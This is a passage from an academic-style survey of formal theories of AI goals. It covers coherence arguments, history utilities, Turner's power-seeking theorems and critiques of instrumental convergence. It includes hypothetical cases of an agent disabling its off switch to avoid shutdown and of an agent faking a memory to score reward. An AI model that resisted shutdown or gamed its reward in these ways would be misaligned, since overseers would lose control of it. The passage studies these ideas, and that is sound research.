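Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent that decided every bet by a coin toss would always have at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would carry no information.

The extension also covers agents that can't fully observe the state, even those to which all states look the same. This is possible because an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right place, and the goals in the proof have no deadline. The agent only has to choose the better bet at the start, and it can then achieve a goal without ever being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to what the agent observes, and may fail if delay is penalized.

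Cifuentes also simplifies the bets. In the original proof, a goal has to list every possible order of successes and failures, and five successes in ten attempts alone can occur in 252 orders. The new proof needs only two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. If a perfect agent would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row, the probability of success must be between 0.276 and 0.318. Varying the length of both runs narrows the range further.

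Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent can meet a uniform standard over all these goals. Suppose an agent achieves some goal with 90% of the best possible probability. If a deeper goal requires it to do this 22 times, its chance of success falls below 10% of the best possible, because 0.9²² is about 0.098. For any δ below 1, an agent that isn't optimal will fail to meet the standard on some sufficiently deep goal.

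For a real agent, δ is likely to rise with n. This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires the standard to hold only up to a fixed depth, but it gives less reason to expect that deeper goals will reveal an ever more accurate model.

The formal proof covers only policies that depend on the current state and the goal. In the test world, these policies already fail at "eventually C, next A, next A", because a policy that leaves A once will leave it again. The proof therefore supports few conclusions about agents with memory. The argument from repetition still applies to such agents if they do no better on later attempts than on the first.

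Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using bets whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For a transition that passes, with n attempts and δ below one half, the error is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is 0.037 for 100 attempts, compared with 0.053 from the earlier theorem. For 1,000 attempts, the earlier theorem gives a tighter bound, 0.017 compared with 0.032, because the part of the new bound that depends on δ doesn't shrink as n grows.

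The test also requires a good estimate of the true probability in advance, so it can check what an agent knows but can't be used to discover how the world works. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent found nearly optimal routes to a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when the task involved transitions that had failed.

### Goals as programs that score behaviour

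In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) criticise the practice of turning every goal directly into a reward function. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) instead represent a goal as a program that scores a record of behaviour. The program can require events to happen in a certain order, count how often they happen and reuse parts of other programs.

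"Goals as Reward-Producing Programs" describes an experiment on the goals people invent. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and made up a game for one player, with a scoring system. The researchers collected 98 usable games and translated them by hand into a language based on PDDL. Each program describes how to play and how to score, and may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. One game awards points for throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. To score a player, an interpreter turns the program into something like a reward machine and runs it on a record of what the player did.

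The games reflected common sense about objects. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. The games also shared many parts. Of 126 different structures in the programs, the five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then built a system to generate new games. It learned to distinguish the participants' programs from randomly damaged copies, then searched for varied programs that scored well by this measure. Another 100 people rated real and generated games on seven qualities, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. Ratings of generated games of the same general type as a participant's game did not differ significantly from those of real games. Generated games of new types were rated harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. The raters often disagreed,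 so the study could have missed modest differences.

The study shows that programs can express a wide range of playful goals, but it is weaker evidence that people represent goals this way. The instructions required a scoring system, and the researchers left out games that were unclear or too complicated to translate. Davidson and colleagues also say it isn't obvious how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school.

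Programs in general can express more than reward machines because they can count without limit. A program could reward an agent in the test world only while it has been to C more often than to B. But programs, like unrestricted utility functions, exclude no finite path unless we limit their length or the parts they can use.

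## Utilities over complete histories

A history utility assigns a number to every complete path, and the numbers don't have to follow any pattern. Most of the goals described so far are special cases. A target set assigns 1 to the paths that reach it and 0 to the rest, a discounted sum assigns each path its return, and a formula in temporal logic assigns 1 to the paths that satisfy it and 0 to the rest. A history utility can also express the errand to C, by assigning 1 to A C A A A … and 0 to every other path. As we saw at the start, the same method can make any path the goal, however pointless.

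### How any policy becomes optimal

Take any policy π that doesn't choose at random, and define

u(path) = 1 if every action on the path is the one π picks at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always scores 1, and no policy can score more, so π is optimal. This is true even if actions can fail, because u depends on the agent's choices, not their results. If the move from A to C sometimes fails, an agent that follows the policy "always go to C" still scores 1 on the path A A C C …, since it chose C every time.

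All five behaviours in the test world have a function of this kind, and so does a robot that only twitches. The functions for Circuit and Direct each give 0 to the other behaviour.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) uses a step-by-step version that others had proposed. The agent gets 1 for each action that the policy would have picked after the same history, and 0 for any other action. This works if the process never ends, but it can fail if the agent's actions affect when it ends. Suppose the policy is to leave through an exit on the first step and, if still inside, to stay put from then on. An agent that follows the policy earns 1 before the process ends. An agent that wrongly stays put on the first step gets 0 for that step but 1 for each later one, for a total of 9 after ten steps. Scoring the whole path solves this, because a single wrong action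 reduces the total to 0.

### Shah's argument

An agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If it will pay a cent for each swap it likes, it can trade an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and end up with an apple again but three cents poorer. Coherence arguments use cases like this to show that an agent's preferences should satisfy axioms such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and so fit some utility function.

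Some writers on AI risk argue that a superintelligent agent would have corrected any incoherence that people could notice, so it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. They conclude that it would pursue some goal, and that it would be dangerous if that goal were even slightly wrong.

Shah accepts that such an agent would look like a maximiser, but replies that every possible agent does. Three of Shah's examples have no goal in the ordinary sense:

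- a robot that constantly twitches
- an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A"
- an agent that follows a list in which someone has randomly filled in an action for every history

In the test world, where each action is named after a place, the second agent follows the policy "always go to A". This policy has A as a target state in Flint's sense, although the agent chooses A only because of its name. If someone swapped the names of A and C, the agent would take Direct's route instead. For ten steps in the test world, the third agent needs a list of 29,524 entries, one for each history after which it has to move.

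Shah argues that such agents could still be intelligent. The twitching robot could contain an accurate model of the world, and know how to bring about different outcomes, without using any of this to choose its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but points out that this is a fact about designers. The mathematics alone doesn't allow us to infer goals from intelligence.

Shah does expect goal-directed behaviour from most agents that explicitly store a utility function and maximise it. A stored function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions are more likely to describe something we would recognise as a goal.

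The same distinction affects warnings about slightly wrong utility functions. If a function over histories wrongly assigns 1 instead of 0 to one history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong, but the mistake is not catastrophic. But a mistake about a general concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, could affect a vast number of histories. The warnings therefore apply to functions built from such concepts, which are a small and unusual subset of all functions over histories.

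The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is still useful. The test world has 59,049 ten-step paths, which form about 1.7 billion pairs and infinitely many gambles. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, 59,049 numbers are enough to determine its choice in every case. The axioms can also rule out some patterns of choice between gambles, such as the delivery van's limit on average emissions, but only if an outcome doesn't include the act of choosing it. If it does, the function u makes those choices optimal too.

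*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step, the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies worse than an available alternative. Suppose an agent prefers a fresh apple to a bruised one but can't compare either with a pear. It might swap the fresh apple for the pear and then the pear for the bruised apple, and end up worse off without acting against a preference. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse, even though its preferences are still incomplete and so no utility function represents them.

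### Coherence over states and over paths

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, largely agrees with Shah and distinguishes two things that "coherent behaviour" could mean:

- Definition 1: outcomes are states of the world at one moment. Behaviour is coherent if some assignment of values to states makes every observed choice the best one, taking into account the states the agent can reach later.
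- Definition 2: outcomes are complete paths. Behaviour is coherent if some utility function over paths makes every observed choice the best one.

Ngo describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go to Berkeley and another $50 to return. Suppose it starts with $1,000, and each purchase shows that it prefers its destination to its current location.

| Choice | Less preferred | More preferred |
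|---|---|---|
| First | San Francisco with $1,000 | San Jose with $950 |
| Second | San Jose with $950 | Berkeley with $900 |
| Third | Berkeley with $900 | San Francisco with $850 |

If the agent's preferences are transitive, it prefers being in San Francisco with $850 to being there with $1,000. An agent that values money can't have that preference, so its behaviour is incoherent under definition 1. Under definition 2, the agent may prefer circular paths.

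This trip is Circuit with a fare for each move. With the fares, no assignment of rewards to cities can make the trip optimal, because the agent would save money by staying in its favourite city.

The conclusion from definition 1 seems right for an agent that is confused about where it wants to be, but people often pay to end up where they started. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has exploited someone who bought a ticket to Paris and another home. The traveller just wanted to visit Paris, which is the same kind of goal as the errand to C.

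Ngo gives other examples of goals that definition 1 excludes. An author may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo also thinks that people who care about duties or virtues care about paths more than states, and that almost everyone does so to some extent.

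In a formal model, we could add a record to the state, as we did for Visit, but the author's case shows a limit of this method. In a real library, the record is an object that someone could lose or forge, so there may be no single moment that contains enough information to show whether the author succeeded. One objection is that the laws of physics appear to be reversible, in which case the exact present state determines the whole past. Ngo sets this aside because predictions about behaviour shouldn't depend on such fine physical detail. If the objection were right, a utility over states could depend on the past in any way, and definition 1 would be as permissive as definition 2.

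Definition 1 may be that permissive anyway, because no real-world state recurs exactly. The traveller returns to San Francisco slightly older and with memories of the trip. Ngo compares this with someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. We would normally call this inconsistent, but accepting the second offer leads to having an ice cream and remembering the refusal, an outcome the first offer could not produce. No axiom forbids an agent from caring a great deal about that difference.

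Indifference and unusual beliefs cause similar trouble. If every state has the same value and moving carries no penalty, no choice is a mistake. An agent rewarded only at C might also go round the circuit because it believes that any other move would trap it forever in a worthless state. Given this belief, Circuit is its best policy, and because it never tries another move, it never finds out that the belief is false. We could require reasonable beliefs and limit indifference, but the axioms don't specify which beliefs are reasonable or how much indifference is too much.

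Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor way to predict real behaviour, and prefers to speak of goal-directedness, which is admittedly a matter of judgement. In a later note on the post, Ngo doubted whether the two definitions were useful but stood by the broad argument.

### How finely to distinguish outcomes

Philosophers had already discussed this problem as the individuation of outcomes, the question of which differences make two outcomes distinct. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because climbing frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing in the Alps to staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly.

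These preferences go round in a circle if "staying at home" is one outcome. Maurice can reply that it is two, since staying at home is cowardly only if he has turned down the Alps. His preferences then form an ordinary ranking:

1. staying at home instead of going to Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. climbing in the Alps
4. staying at home instead of climbing

The reply is reasonable, but the same method could excuse any circle of preferences, so transitivity would never rule anything out. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, while the exact pattern of static on a television would not. Transitivity can then rule out some preferences, but applying it requires a separate judgement about which preferences are rational.

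According to James Dreier, no behaviour can show whether Maurice ranks staying at home after turning down Rome differently from staying at home after turning down the Alps. Maurice can never choose between the two, because only one is available on any occasion. Dreier instead looks at whether Maurice was really drawing the distinction. If Maurice hadn't thought of staying at home as two different options, we can call his preferences inconsistent.

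Another proposal is to group paths together if nothing in our world is likely to care about the difference between them. A robot that twitches in one random pattern would then have the same outcome as a robot that twitches in another, so no utility function could single out the first pattern. In the test world, for example, we could describe a ten-step path only by where it ends and whether it has been to C. This replaces 59,049 possible utilities with five:

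| | Ends at A | Ends at B | Ends at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never been to C | 512 paths | 512 paths | none |
| Has been to C | 19,171 paths | 19,171 paths | 19,683 paths |

Visit is now one of 19,171 equally good paths, and no utility can make Circuit the only optimum. The grouping excludes pointless goals, but it depends on facts about what people, animals or other systems care about. Shah's conclusion still holds for arguments that use the axioms alone. Choosing the groups is the same kind of decision as choosing a framing for Wellman and Doyle's goals.

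### Goals assumed and goals inferred

One reply to Shah is that coherence arguments start with an agent that cares about outcomes and show how it should weigh them, which makes expected utility the right mathematics for describing such agents. The arguments were never meant to show that an intelligent agent has goals.

Read this way, the arguments are compatible with everything Shah says. Shah makes a similar observation about Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, an influential paper that assumes AI systems have goals and then argues that they will turn those goals into utility functions and protect them. But anyone who wants to predict that a future system will have goals needs other evidence, perhaps from how people will build it. Even when we know an agent has a goal, we learn little from the fact that it maximises some history utility until we restrict the utilities.

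Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that a system seems goal-directed to us when modelling it as a maximiser is our best way to predict it. A program could predict the twitching robot just by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that used the robot's utility function would be longer and predict no better, because it would have to model the world, work out the consequences of each possible movement and then select the movements that the robot in fact makes. A chess program, however, is much easier to predict by asking what move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

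Shah replied that this is a sound account of what people mean by goal-directed but can't support an argument about danger. Many people without technical training have no better model of a laptop than that it is trying to do something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. A second version of Fernandez's definition depends less on the observer. It requires the shortest program that predicts the system to model it as a maximiser. This excludes the laptop if a short mechanical description of it exists, even if its owner doesn't know that description.

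### A pressure towards coherence

Grace makes a different objection, that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible when the important question is what is likely. Coherence can make some behaviours more common than others even if no behaviour is impossible for a maximiser.

This could happen because coherence depends on what is inside an agent as well as on what it does. Grace imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy where they are, while the other are stuck there because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, a utility function over histories may perfectly fit the movements of a twitching creature even if it twitches because its actual preferences conflict. If the creature can notice and resolve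 the conflict, its behaviour will change.

Grace's more realistic case is an assistant program that buys someone a gym membership in three steps:

| Step | Price per week | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Basic membership | $5 | use of the gym |
| Upgrade | $7 | use of the gym, plus morning classes |
| Off-peak discount | $6 | use of the gym in the evenings only |

The person ends up paying a dollar more than at the start for less use of the gym. The program might prefer this exact sequence, or might prefer agreeing to offers. But if it prefers better memberships and lower prices, and has weighed them differently at each step, it has a reason to change. Its makers and users have the same reason to change it, and a rival program without this inconsistency would have an advantage.

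Grace also argues that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anything between 10 and 15 blue ones is much more likely to end up with a fixed exchange rate of about 12 than with a preference for one particular sequence of trades. An agent with a fixed rate also wastes less effort working against itself. A company wastes effort this way when each new chief executive reverses the last one's policies.

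The weak point is the idea of an internal preference. We have some idea what this means in people and couples, but Grace admits that it isn't obvious what it would be in a machine. Grace tentatively suggests that it could be a tendency to act in ways that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. This describes behaviour, so the original problem may return. One critical comparison is with a computer game character's health points. They are related to real health, and we can prove things about them within the game, but a doctor designing an artificial liver would learn nothing from trying to maximise them.

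The argument also doesn't establish how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people still violate the axioms in well-known experiments, after hundreds of thousands of years in which the pressure could have acted on them. An agent with nothing like preferences might have no such internal pressure, though its makers or competitors could still apply some. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts similarly concludes that advanced AI need not be coherent or goal-directed, but that systems already goal-directed to a small degree do seem to face some pressure in that direction.

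### Does training remove odd preferences?

A later reply to Shah is based on how agents are produced. If training scores an agent on what happens later, it will usually remove strategies that go round in circles, because they score poorly. Natural selection does the same to animals that waste energy. On this view, an agent could in theory strongly prefer one pointless history, but that preference wouldn't survive training.

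This is correct in the test world for some ways of grading. With the earlier reward for being at C, training should replace Circuit with Direct. But with the reward for Circuit's three moves, training would teach the agent to go around the circuit forever. Training also can't remove a preference that never affects the grade. If every training run lasts 100 steps, an agent that follows Direct for 1,000 steps and then switches to Circuit gets full marks.

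Shah's defenders therefore answer that the reply depends on an extra premise, that training selects agents for the outcomes they bring about. They often accept this premise, since developers do train AI systems this way. Part of the remaining disagreement is over the term "coherence arguments", which one side uses for the theorems alone and the other uses for a wider family that includes facts about training and competition.

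An example from this debate shows why the premise matters. A class of teenagers trades on a pretend stock market, but none of them cares about making pretend money. They only want to move the prices to numbers they find funny. Obvious opportunities for profit would remain, because nobody wants the profit. The counterargument is that these traders would soon run out of money, and anyone who did care about profit would come to dominate the market. It seems the market would select for coherence in this way, but only if the class contains such a person and the broke traders can't get more money.

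### What a utility function ranges over

We can also restrict history utilities by what they depend on at each step. A Cartesian world model separates an agent from its environment and uses four maps to describe what passes between them. Any of these maps may involve chance.

| Map | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| observe | state of the environment and action | observation |
| orient | observation and internal state | new internal state |
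| decide | internal state | action |
| execute | state of the environment and action | new state of the environment |

A utility function can depend on environment states, observations, internal states, actions or any combination of these. It may also depend on the time, and the agent maximises the expected sum of utility over all steps. A paperclip maximiser, a standard example in discussions of AI risk, values the number of paperclips that exist, so its utility depends on environment states. The utility of a person who wants both a better world and their own happiness depends on environment states and internal states. The utility of a system that values different answers to different questions depends on internal states and actions.

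The framework's "twitch-bot" has no sensors or memory. Its utility depends only on its present action, with 1 for twitching and 0 for anything else. A robot that wants to twitch as often as possible also has a utility over actions, but it counts future twitches too. Suppose there is a 1% chance after each step that someone will switch it off, and it can spend the first step disabling the switch. Over 1,000 steps, it would average about 100 twitches if it left the switch alone and 999 if it disabled it. It would therefore disable the switch, while twitch-bot would never give up a twitch to do so.

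In the errand to C, if the record of past visits is in the agent's own memory, the earlier reward for Visit depends on both the environment and the agent's internal state. But if the agent could edit its memory, it would do better to stay at A and give itself a false memory of visiting C. Ngo's musician would refuse to accept such a memory.

The type of a utility function does not restrict behaviour much by itself. If the function can change with time, we can give a reward of 1/2ᵗ for being at a chosen path's location at time t. Each of the five behaviours is then the only optimum for some utility over environment states. The utility constructed this way for Visit makes the agent behave like the clock-following agent in the first section.

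Behaviour often doesn't reveal the type either. Someone's refusal to enter a perfect simulation suggests that they care about the environment and not just about observations, but they could also care only about observations and intensely dislike the one they would have on entering. A thermostat is harder to classify because each observation corresponds to exactly one internal state, so a utility function over observations describes it as simply as one over internal states.

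The framework also includes agents that value having a particular decision rule, whatever its consequences. Such an agent behaves exactly like one that ignores later steps and, at each step, gets a utility of 1 for taking the action the rule picks in its current internal state. This is Shah's function with the internal state in place of the history. A person who keeps promises purely on principle could have a utility function of this form, and so could the twitching robot.

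## When a random goal favours keeping options open

Some writers on AI expect most goals to give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, just as a robot whose goal is to keep twitching has a reason to disable its off switch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range of final goals favour the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. To test this in a formal model, we have to work out which actions most goals favour, and the answer depends on how the model represents goals.

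### Two thirds or a half

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right. Going left leads to a dead end, where the agent stays. Going right leads to a junction, where it can choose between two other end states, P and Q. Suppose also that a goal assigns a value to each of the three end states, and that we draw these values independently at random from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest value. Going right is the better first move with probability 2/3, because it lets the agent reach two of the three.

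Now suppose a goal assigns a value to each complete sequence of actions. With two actions available at each of two steps, there are four sequences. The two that begin with going left leave the agent in the same dead end, but the goal can still assign them different values. Each of the four sequences is the best with probability 1/4, so going right is better with probability only 1/2.

The gap widens if the agent keeps moving. Suppose it makes ten more choices, which are each between P and Q if it went right but change nothing if it went left.

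| What gets a random value | Possibilities on the left | Possibilities on the right | Probability that right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final place | 1 | 2 | 0.667 |
| The sequence of places | 1 | 1,024 | 0.999 |
| The sequence of actions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.5 |

The tie in the last row doesn't depend on how we draw the values. If a utility favours going left, swapping the values of each pair of sequences that differ only in their first action gives a utility that favours going right. Repeating the swap restores the original utility, so equally many utilities favour each direction. The best behaviour for a random utility therefore looks like random twitching.

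Adding a record of past actions to the state, which helped with several earlier goals, would turn the first row into the last. The last row also assumes that an agent in the dead end still has choices. If the dead end switched the agent off, the left side would contain only one sequence of actions, and the tendency to go right would return.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general results of this kind for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where a goal is a reward for each state. They define the power of a state as the best return available from it, averaged over a range of reward functions. They leave out the reward for the state itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

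power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the highest expected return from s, and E is the average over reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

In the test world, every place has a power of 3/4, because the agent can go straight from anywhere to the best of the three places and stay there. So no move changes the agent's power, and under random rewards Direct and Stay are each optimal with probability 1/3. If the way out of C were blocked, C's power would fall to 1/2, but going there would still be optimal for a third of random rewards.

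Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by placing each reward function in a family with every version that rearranges its rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many versions support it as count against it.

The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. The larger side must include a copy of the smaller side's options, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every option on the smaller side into one on the larger side. At the fork, we can swap the dead end with P. If an arrangement of rewards makes the dead end the best final state, exchanging the rewards of the dead end and P makes P the best. Different arrangements remain different after the exchange, so at least as many favour going right as going left.

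This argument depends only on where the agent ends up, so it applies to average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. The theorem is that policies with the highest average reward tend to end up in the larger set of long-run options. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to escape a nearby ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

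With a lower γ, the step spent at the junction also matters. If the dead end, the junction, P and Q all have independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, going right is better with probability

1/2 + γ/6.

The probability that a random goal favours the junction over the dead end is 1/2 when the discount factor γ is 0, because the agent then compares only the rewards of those two states. It is 0.65 when γ is 0.9 and approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

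For any γ below 1, some reward functions reverse the majority. Rewards of 1, 1, 0.95 and 0 can be arranged over these four states in 12 ways, and with γ = 0.9, going left is better in seven of them. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that holds for every γ, but it requires a closer match between the two sides than the fork provides. They also prove that power changes continuously with γ, but leave it to future work to connect optimal actions at γ = 1 with those at slightly lower values.

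The action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most goals. In one counterexample, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, while the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

### Agents that don't optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that similar tendencies appear in agents that don't choose the best option. In its simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

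| How the agent chooses | Result across the six assignments |
|---|---|
| Highest utility | fruit in four, ghost in two |
| Lowest utility | fruit in four, ghost in two |
| At random, with higher utilities much more likely | fruit more likely in four, ghost in two |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | fruit certain in two, even chance in four |

These methods are all retargetable, since changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. Suppose each setting that leads to the ghost can be rearranged in n ways that lead to fruit, and no two of the rearranged settings are the same. Then at least n times as many settings lead to fruit as to the ghost. Here n is 2, because we can swap the ghost's utility with that of either fruit. An agent that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

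The tendency therefore reflects how many outcomes lie on each side and doesn't require intelligence, so even an agent that picks a final outcome at random tends to survive. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish this from choosing each action at random. They compare the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. At the fork, an agent that picks a random final outcome goes right with probability 2/3, while one that tosses a coin for each move goes right with probability 1/2.

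Competence still matters, because an agent can't be redirected to outcomes it can't reach. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever items the designer rewards. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms might stay in the first room for a key if keys are worth more than swords, but swapping the rewards would make it leave to get a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. They also point out that a trained agent doesn't necessarily pursue the reward used to train it.

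### Do random goals tell us about real agents?

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's thesis by giving an imaginary superintelligence random desires. Each possible world gets an independent random value, with the same average for every world and no bias towards high or low values. The superintelligence is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, but when it has three or more, some can be more likely than others to be its favourite. Gallow finds that its choices are biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later.

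The third bias is the tendency to go right at the fork. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for five days. Each day it can take the prize and end the game, or wait, but it must take the last prize if it gets that far. If the prizes have independent random values, the first is the best with probability 1/5, so there is a 4/5 chance that the agent should wait. Gallow allows desires to depend on the agent's choices as well as the prize. The bias remains even then, because the agent has no more choices to make after taking a prize, whereas the agent in our dead end went on making pointless ones.

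Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Random desires favour playing, because more of the possible plans begin with playing. The biases can also be weak. In a choice between three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, even if one is shutdown.

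Other philosophers question the thesis's step from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would do worse if it stopped to acquire resources. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments for the thesis need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the conclusions about danger. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute one of the biases Gallow describes, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

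Gallow's assumption that values are independent is also questionable, because real goals usually give similar outcomes similar values. If P and Q always had the same value, going right would be better only half the time. Replying to readers of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asked critics of the random draw which probability distribution they would use instead. Anyone who uses the theorems to predict what real agents will do has to answer the same question.

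Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the result depends heavily on how many states each option leads to. The shutdown state could be replaced with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can't leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. At the fork, replacing the dead end with a locked room with ten end states would reduce the probability that right is better from 2/3 to 2/12.

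Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because its states are too similar for the differences to matter, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. A defender could accept this and count only differences that goals are likely to be about, so that shutdown is one outcome and the rest of the world contains many. This seems reasonable, but it requires a judgement about how finely to distinguish outcomes, as history utilities did, and the theorems don't provide a basis for it.

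Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about how an actual agent will behave by rearranging its values. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of options, many more arrangements favour crime, but the person is hardly more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, training might make some arrangements of an AI system's values far more likely than others.

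Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. But counting arrangements can't establish how hard this is. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes the related point that theorems which assume almost nothing about designers show at most that designers should use some judgement.

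An agent that avoids shutdown also won't necessarily take power from people. In the theorems, an agent has more power when it is better able to achieve its goals, and Thorstad notes that its goal could be to save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

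Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may have limited predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing more about its goals. The fork is an easy case because the right side contains a copy of everything on the left and more. If left led to a library and right to a workshop, each with opportunities that the other lacked, we might be unable to rank them without knowing more about what the agent wanted. Tarsney expects the claim to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

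## Measuring whether a goal explains behaviour

The theorems about random goals predict behaviour from a goal. To find out whether a particular system has a goal, we have to start with its behaviour and check whether assuming a goal predicts that behaviour better than a rival account does.

Daniel Dennett calls the use of goals for prediction the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent and expect it to do whatever its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. The main alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Dennett thinks attributing goals is justified when it helps us predict behaviour. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it heats when the room is too cold" and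 "it wants the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go well is a clear case, because "it wants to win" is short, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the two stances into competing hypotheses. A device is a rule that gives the system's next action from what it has observed and done so far. An agent has a utility function and usually picks the best action for it. Each class contains many hypotheses, and the probability that a class gives to a path is a weighted average over its members. If the two classes are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

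P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / [P(path | agents) + P(path | devices)].

For the test world, suppose a device is a table with the chance of each move from each place, and that all such tables are equally likely. An agent has the goal of being at A, B or C, each with probability 1/3, and makes wrong moves at a fixed rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a given goal, a path with w wrong moves out of T then has the probability

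1 / [2ʷ × (T + 1) × (number of ways to choose w moves out of T)].

The factor 2ʷ appears because two of the three possible moves are wrong at every step. None of Direct's 30 moves is wrong for the goal of being at C, so the path's probability is 1/31 given that goal and 1/93 given agents as a class. Its probability given the devices is 1/1,395, so the odds are 15 to 1 in favour of an agent.

| Behaviour, 30 moves | Best goal | Probability of an agent |
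|---|---|---|
| Direct | be at C | 0.94 |
| Visit | be at A | 0.88 |
| Stay | be at A | 0.84 |
| Detour | be at C | 0.41 |
| Circuit | none fits | less than one in a billion |

Detour scores badly because of its one wasted move. An agent that makes one mistake in 30 moves could make it at any step and in either of two ways, so the probability under the goal is spread over 60 paths. In a device's table, the move adds only one entry, "from A, go to B". Visit counts as an agent, but for the wrong reason, because the method treats the trip to C as a mistake by an agent that wants to be at A.

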